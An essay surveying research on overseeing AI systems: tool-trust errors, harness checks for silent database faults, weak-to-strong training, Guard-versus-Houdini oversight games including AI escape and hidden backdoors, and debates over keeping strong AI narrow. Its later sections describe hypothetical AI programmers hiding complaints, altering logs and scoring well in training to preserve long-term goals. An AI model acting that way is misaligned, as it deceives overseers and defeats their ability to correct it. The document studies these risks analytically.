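Language models sometimes ignore a tool's correct output. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models that write and run programs to solve mathematics problems. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model had reasoned that the answer was 18. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model still answered 18.

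For every model and every set of problems, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result like this. For a model that gets 40% of the problems wrong, that is at least 6% of all problems. Xu and colleagues reduced these errors by measuring how confidently the model had written its program. If confidence was high, they told the model to accept the result. Otherwise, they told it to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

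A computer is superhuman at arithmetic. But the model writes the program, so the result also depends on whether the model stated the problem correctly. A model that always accepted the result would therefore make mistakes too.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested the opposite error in 1,920 trials with six models, tampering with the models' tools in some trials and leaving the rest untouched for comparison. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the untouched trials, though some of these alarms were reasonable because the test environments produce their own errors.

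If doubt is normally distributed, these rates mean that the models' doubt was about 0.84 standard deviations stronger when a value was wrong. In the earlier example of rare errors, the controller had a difference of 1.5 standard deviations and still had to let most errors through. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, only about one in 23 of these models' alarms would be correct.

Reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same families. They changed their plans more often but didn't recover from the fault more often. Telling a model to check each result didn't change how often it noticed a fault.

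A faulty tool can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. In *ToolGate* (2026), which used image tools, this happened in 43 of the 309 cases where the model had been right and the tool was wrong. The labels behind these counts are unreliable, since two rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases.

There is less evidence about misstated problems. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that one wrong but well-formed value in a request raises the rate of wrong answers by 22.0 percentage points, and by 44.7 points when the tool runs without an error message. These figures measure the harm a misstated request does, but not how often models misstate requests.

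### A warning is often not enough

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies databases that ignore part of a request without reporting an error. If a model requests the number of liver samples from women but gets the name of one filter slightly wrong, the database may return the number of all liver samples. The paper reports faults of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research databases. One count was 691 times too large.

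They then built a test catalogue of 400 records with similar faults, and a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The number of samples that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. For example, if there are 120 liver samples, a database that ignores the second condition will return 120 for both counts, which add up to 240 instead of 120.

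The table shows how often models reported a wrong count when there was a fault.

| Response to a failed check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| The harness warns the model | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| It warns and allows the answer "unknown" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| It withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

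Most of the models often reported the count even after a warning, although the open models became less confident in it. Sol heeded warnings, but when the researchers told it to run the check itself, it overcorrected, and its accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 98.6% to 29.2%.

Withholding the count prevents wrong answers but rarely leads to right ones. When a fault was present, the open models gave the correct count 2.4% of the time, down from 16.4% without the check. On six new types of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing their method, wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

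A harness could check a chess engine in a similar way. If it swaps the colours, flips the board and changes whose turn it is, the engine should give the same score from the other side's point of view. This would expose some faults, but not a blind spot that affects both colours equally, as KataGo's seems to.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

An overseer can also train a stronger system, instead of judging its outputs one by one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with language models. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. They measured success as

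performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and the student gets 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of it. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident.

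The results on chess puzzles were worse. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost none with the weakest supervisors. With the same supervisor, stronger students recovered a smaller share. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) describes the same pattern but seems to restate these results rather than retest them. The best method for chess was to train in stages, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one.

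QUEEN, a chess model that explains its moves, shows how much a strong judge adds. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained it on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, after removing those with mistakes. This left QUEEN almost 300 points below Sol, although Sol had less time to think when it wrote the explanations. QUEEN overtook Sol only in the later rounds of training, when Stockfish helped select the training material. Another version started with explanations generated from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation instead of Sol's explanations, and it was stronger than QUEEN at each of the first four stages. QUEEN did surpass its teacher, but it had the help of Leela's network and a much stronger judge than Sol.

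### An Elo rating for overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models compete with stronger ones. An overseer, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each model gets separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini, and the usual Elo formula converts the gap between the two players' ratings into the Guard's chance of winning.

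The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assume that as general ability increases, a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model can't get any better at the game. The slope can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

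They also calculated what would happen in a chain, where each model that a Guard has successfully overseen becomes the Guard for a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, and the system at the top is 400 points stronger than the first Guard. The formula then gives the whole chain a 36% chance of success with a single step, 41% with two steps of 200 points, and 33% with four steps of 100 points.

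For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

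The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time. The last two rates are close to the 9% that a player 400 points weaker would score in an ordinary game. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped.

In both lines of work, general systems oversee other general systems. A Houdini has the goal of making the Guard fail, can talk to it, and can choose from a wide range of actions. Stockfish returns moves and scores for the positions it receives, and it has no goal that involves the controller. So the 9.4% for Wargames can't be used to estimate how often a person would lose control of a chess engine. Burns's student models also differ from Stockfish, because they learned their task from the weak model's labels, while Stockfish's goal doesn't depend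 on its user's skill.

The method does carry over, since researchers could measure how many of an engine's errors a controller catches as each gets stronger. In Debate, better models became better Guards but not better Houdinis, so oversight improved as models did. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, mainly because more of their hidden code worked, not because they hid it better. The results on chess puzzles suggest that a weak judge will help less as the gap in strength grows.

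### How AI controllers differ from human ones

A general model can check every output of a narrow system at any hour, which no person can do. The cost of these checks depends heavily on the model. In the contests run by Plomecka and colleagues, a turn cost 27.74 cents with Gemini 4 Carbon and 0.13 cents with GPT-6 Luna, adjusted for differences between the ten games. Forty decisions would cost about $11 with Carbon and about 5 cents with Luna. Luna ranked last among the 39 models, so the cheapest controller may also be a poor one.

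Unlike people, a model doesn't tire of watching a display on which little happens, but it can be inconsistent. When Kraishan ran the same model twice on the same task without a fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a fault, models called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, where two human controllers might not. Adding a different model doesn't necessarily help. When Dip and colleagues had another language model judge the database results without the extra counts, it had no more information than the model it was checking, and wrong answers fell only from 74.0% to 71.7%. A general model and a chess engine may share fewer errors, because the general model learned chess largely from human writing and the engine learned it from engine games. That helps only if the general model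 is right often enough when the engine is wrong, which nobody seems to have measured.

AI controllers would at least make a small advantage over an engine easier to measure. A correspondence player might need decades to play enough games to show one. A general model could play a thousand games with Stockfish's help against Stockfish alone, from lopsided openings and with equal computing time. At 28 cents a move and 60 moves a game, running the model would cost about $17,000.

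## Would keeping the strongest systems narrow make AI safer?

A chess player can use Stockfish without worrying about what it might do outside the game. Several writers on AI safety hope that people could use far more powerful systems almost as comfortably, as long as each system does a limited job and people make the wider decisions. They disagree about what to limit and how long the arrangement would last.

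### People with tools against machines with long-term goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over...* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman discuss the fear that AI systems with goals of their own could take control from humanity. They point out that humans would have AI too, though people often picture a contest between machines and unaided humans.

They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Somebody can judge a bridge design, a piece of software or the result of a chess game on its own merits, so these are short-term goals. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

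1. AI with long-term goals can take control only if it can defeat people who have powerful short-term AI.
2. Short-term AI can supply most of AI's useful power, in fields such as engineering, programming and security.
3. Greater intelligence adds little to long-term strategy, because the distant future is too unpredictable.
4. So AI with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people with short-term AI.

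Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a plan the human executive can understand and check. An AI executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of variations can justify, and the firm's owners would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

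In a footnote, they suggest that tournaments for human-engine chess teams died out because the humans were no longer needed. This doesn't refute their argument, because they count winning a chess game as a short-term goal. They want the person to run the firm, which doesn't involve correcting the engineers' calculations.

### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the usual assumption that a superintelligent system would be an agent, something like a single mind that chooses actions to achieve its goals. He proposes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for people.

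Eric Drexler assumes that people want AI to get tasks done and that all of these tasks, including AI research, can be automated. A collection of services that could do everything would be as general as any agent. He concludes that people could have general superintelligence without putting one agent in charge of it. In his EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

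Drexler's account still includes agents. In a sentence quoted on the EA Forum, he calls them "a class of service-providing products" and says progress in AI does not require them. His argument therefore shows at most that people could do without a central agent, not that nobody will build one.

### Practising on models that know more than their users

In her 2021 case for aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, Ajeya Cotra argues that researchers should practise supervising existing models now, because these already surpass some people at some tasks but are too weak to cause a catastrophe. She reasons that people will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than almost everybody at almost everything, and that engineers learn mostly by building and improving prototypes.

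Her main example was the language model GPT-3, which probably held more medical knowledge than most people but did not reliably use it when asked for advice. In a design she called sandwiching, people with less knowledge than the model try to get good answers from it, and experts with more knowledge then judge the answers.

Cotra thought Go programs were poor material for this because the result of a game is a precise training signal however strong the program becomes, so nobody has to work out how to judge its play. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on her draft that a perfect signal solves only part of the problem, because training could still produce a system with some other goal that happens to lead it to win games. Cotra changed her text to allow for this.

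A reader objected to the word "narrowly", since GPT-3 arguably knew more than the average person about almost anything people write about. The other proposals are ambiguous about narrowness too. A system can be narrow because its goal is limited or because its abilities are, and Stockfish is narrow in both ways. Barak and Edelman's short-term AI needs to be narrow only in its goal, so it might drive cars or trade shares and still know a great deal about people.

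In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes between "short-sighted" systems, whose aims concern only the near future; "narrow" ones, which might do safety research without understanding human psychology; and "unambitious" ones, whose aims are easy to satisfy. The chess record comes from a system with both a limited goal and limited abilities, so it is weak evidence about a system with only one of those limits.

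### Is the distant future too unpredictable to plan for?

Barak and Edelman compare long-term strategy with weather forecasting. Elaborate models help for days or weeks, but beyond that they do no better than a simple rule of thumb.

Suppose a market keeps 80% of its deviation from normal each month, and random events supply the rest of the next month's deviation. A perfect forecaster could then predict 64% of the variation one month ahead, 7% six months ahead and 0.5% a year ahead. At a year ahead, even a superhuman forecaster would hardly do better than one who always predicted a normal month.

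Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected to this reasoning in the LessWrong thread on the essay. She argued that many things that matter don't return to normal, because wealth and technology can keep growing. If two firms start out equal and one grows by 7% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be 76% larger after 30 years, even if neither can predict any particular year. Barak replied that simple methods can capture the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise.

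Kosoy's point seems right, since an advantage can build up without long-range forecasts. But the faster firm may be growing because of better engineering, and a firm run by a human could also get that from short-term AI. The objection therefore weakens the third premise more than it weakens the conclusion.

The essay's other evidence comes from Swedish army tests of conscripts. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if intelligence were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

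Several commenters replied that companies also select for other qualities, which pulls the average down. If these executives were the best one in a thousand by some overall measure of suitability, an average of 0.85 would imply a correlation of about 0.25 between test scores and suitability. A machine ten standard deviations above the human average would then still gain 2.5 standard deviations of suitability if the relationship continued that far, but nobody knows whether it does. In the thread, Edelman, writing as benedelman, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay, which reflects Barak's views more than his own.

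Chess provides little evidence either way. Engines nearly matched the long-term planning of correspondence champions by calculating and evaluating better, so short-range skill can replace a surprising amount of planning. But the argument depends on hidden facts and random events, which chess lacks.

A hostile system might not need a long plan. One commenter suggested that it would choose a simple one that used its engineering skill, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. Barak answered that hacking is a well-specified task, so short-term AI can do it too. The essay also expresses the hope that AI will help people write far more software with formal proofs of security. This is a good reply only if the defenders can trust their own AI.

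### Does a bounded task keep a system's aims bounded?

Barak and Edelman think a system trained on a narrow objective usually keeps to it, because training shapes a system towards the objective it is scored on. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded for each task when its code passes the tests, and that later also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one bad test, accept a low score now and collect easy rewards later. They argue it wouldn't, because training rewarded it for each task separately and never for the total.

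Training a system directly on distant results is also hard. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an untrained system reaches a reward 100 steps away about 37% of the time, but reaches a reward 1,000 steps away only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer short tasks that can be scored quickly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, described two ways in which short tasks could still produce long-term goals. The first begins with a company that trains an AI programmer on results, such as what users report in the first hour after a release:

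1. The AI finds that it can raise its score by hiding complaints or altering logs.
2. The company discovers some of this weeks later and trains the AI not to do it.
3. The AI may learn to stop tampering. It may also learn to avoid any tampering that the company would discover later, which requires it to care about what happens after the task ends.

Suppose 95% of the systems in training have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. If the 95% tamper carelessly and the company keeps removing whatever it catches, it could end up selecting the systems with long-term goals. Christiano guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this sort if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

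The second way needs no tampering. A system that already had a long-term goal, and understood that training might alter that goal, would have a reason to score well to preserve it. During training, it would look the same as a system that only wanted a good score. Christiano gave a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem that simple fixes won't solve. Both figures are guesses, and he put the overall risk of AI takeover at only 10–20%.

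Edelman called the second story speculative but plausible. He said it would defeat the essay's argument only if it happened almost every time, since people need only some powerful systems without long-term goals. Christiano agreed that occasional failures would be much better than consistent ones, but said people might be unable to tell which systems had failed. Barak replied to the first story that a company would divide the work among several AIs, each with its own measure. One would write code, for example, and another would look for bugs. He added that developers might stop training the AIs before deploying them. Christiano thought this could work for some time, but compared the company's managers to people who know nothing about software supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day.

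Evidence from Stockfish can't settle whether keeping the strongest systems narrow makes AI safer, because Stockfish gains nothing by misleading its user. It evaluates only the board and outputs only moves and scores. The rules of chess fix its measure of success, and no user can be persuaded to change them. An AI that writes software works with the logs, tests and people used to grade it, so it may be able to influence its own grade. When KataGo misjudged its rings of stones, it made an error about Go and gained nothing by hiding it. The closest chess evidence on advisers with a reason to deceive comes from two games of Deception Chess, in which people played the deceivers.

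### Can the controller find out in time?

All these proposals need the controller to judge a system's results before the mistakes become too hard to undo. Engineers can test a bridge design before anybody builds the bridge, but code is harder to judge in advance. Christiano contrasts judging code on paper, with the AI explaining each decision, with running it to see what happens. Running it is usually a much better test, especially when the programmer knows more than the judge, but training an AI on the results also rewards tampering.

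A delay in detecting faults matters more when a system works fast. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a fault takes three months to show, the system will have made about 90,000 decisions by then. Limiting how much each decision can change would reduce the damage, but it would also make the system less useful.

People disagree about how often checking solutions is easy. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano*, guesses that most of his differences with Christiano come from this question. If checking is generally easy, people can hand difficult work to AI and inspect the results. A reply to Wentworth objects that the usual claim is only that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

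Even if checking a business strategy is easier than devising one, it may still be too hard for a weaker controller to do reliably. Keeping systems narrow would therefore be safest for tasks whose results come with a certificate the controller can check, such as formal proofs. Short-term tasks don't always produce such a certificate.

### Who would keep a slow controller?

Even if the arrangement is safe, a competitor may do better without it. Karnofsky guesses that AI systems without such limits will eventually be more powerful and useful than those with them. A critic of Drexler's model argued that there is enormous demand for an agent that will make money on request with little or no supervision, and that a collection of services doesn't meet that demand.

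Chess supports this objection. An engine plays fast games less well when it gives the user a choice of moves, and the user may enter the wrong move. When a person adds almost nothing to the result, as in freestyle chess by 2017, even a small delay or an occasional mistake is a reason to remove them.

Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible company boards would blindly trust an AI executive. One commenter added that firms run by humans would have an advantage simply because other people would rather deal with them. Edelman compared using an AI with bad goals to employing a dishonest accountant. Much of the harm falls on the company itself, so it has a reason to be careful.

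Another participant expected most of the harm to fall on everyone else, as it does with climate change. A company could train away each visible problem, and the remaining ones would appear much later. Edelman agreed that the objection would be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on others, but said he was very unsure whether it would. The answer probably differs between industries. An accounting AI that steals from its owner harms that owner, while a trading system that destabilises a market harms many people who never chose to use it.

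A rule that applies to all competitors would remove the disadvantage. Some advocates want governments to prohibit AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, much as they restrict nuclear weapons. Correspondence chess has a mild version of such a rule: only people can enter, which has kept them in charge of engines for decades. However, the federation can't see how much any player contributes, and a government that required a human controller would have the same problem.

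### Approving everything

One LessWrong commenter asked how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into an AI with a "human peripheral". A person who accepts every recommendation is still nominally the controller but no longer prevents any errors.

Evidence from chess and from studies of professionals suggests that when a system is much better than its controller and its errors are hard to spot, the controller gets the best average results by accepting nearly everything. A company that rewards good results will therefore teach its controllers to do this. If it tells them to intervene more often, they will mostly make the results worse, which will give the company another reason to remove them.

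This still leaves the controller some work. A chess player who never changes a move can still decide whether a draw is good enough, and an executive can choose which measure the AI should improve. A controller can also keep the power to stop a system for a specific reason, such as a fact missing from the system's inputs. This power could prevent a disaster even if the controller used it only once in several years. But we can't tell from the chess record how well people would use it, because no chess move is dangerous enough to need it.

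### Work without a clean measure

A chess engine can be narrow and useful because winning is easy to define. Cotra chose advice and summaries for her experiments because success at them is not easy to define, and the same is true of much of the work people want to automate. To use a narrow optimizer for such work, somebody has to replace the real goal with one that can be scored.

Barak answered that companies already do this. An engineer at Amazon proposes a feature by saying how much it will reduce the website's delay, and a manager can understand that target without understanding the code. He also warned that a system trained hard against a learned score eventually does worse by the standard the score was supposed to represent, so he preferred concrete measures.

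In a discussion under *Some Thoughts on Risks from Narrow, Non-Agentic AI*, participants considered what would happen if many organisations worked this way. One worried that AI would make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than others. Another replied that organisations that follow bad measures suffer for it. For example, a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain.

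The reply works when the organisation itself is harmed soon enough to notice. It works less well for a news site that maximises clicks, because its readers may be worse informed for years while the site does well. Chess has only a small version of this problem. Stockfish scores some openings as equal although one side does better when people play them, but records of millions of games reveal the difference. Nobody has a comparable record for most business or political decisions.

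### General agents already exist

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 Years*, he wrote that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well". This claim has some support, since people use general models mostly as services, and one model often calls on many specialised programs.

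A single general model can now write software, give medical advice and direct a chess engine. Giving it one bounded task temporarily limits its goal but doesn't reduce its abilities. Barak and Edelman hoped that researchers might extract useful short-term parts from systems with long-term goals. Christiano knew of no convincing example of this, and Edelman agreed that doing it would probably be extremely hard.

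Keeping the strongest systems narrow could still be useful. Christiano thought that a deliberate focus on narrow systems could significantly, though not indefinitely, delay when problems with AI's goals become fatal. Karnofsky hopes that during such a delay, limited systems could do research on making stronger ones safe, or repair security holes. He also points out that the same systems could speed up the development of more powerful AI, so the delay helps only if developers use it for safety.

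How much capability is lost by keeping the strongest systems narrow depends on the field. In chess nothing is lost, because Stockfish is far stronger than any general model. In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from work with a general model, so we would not have the proof if only narrow systems, such as Lean's checker, had been allowed to be superhuman.
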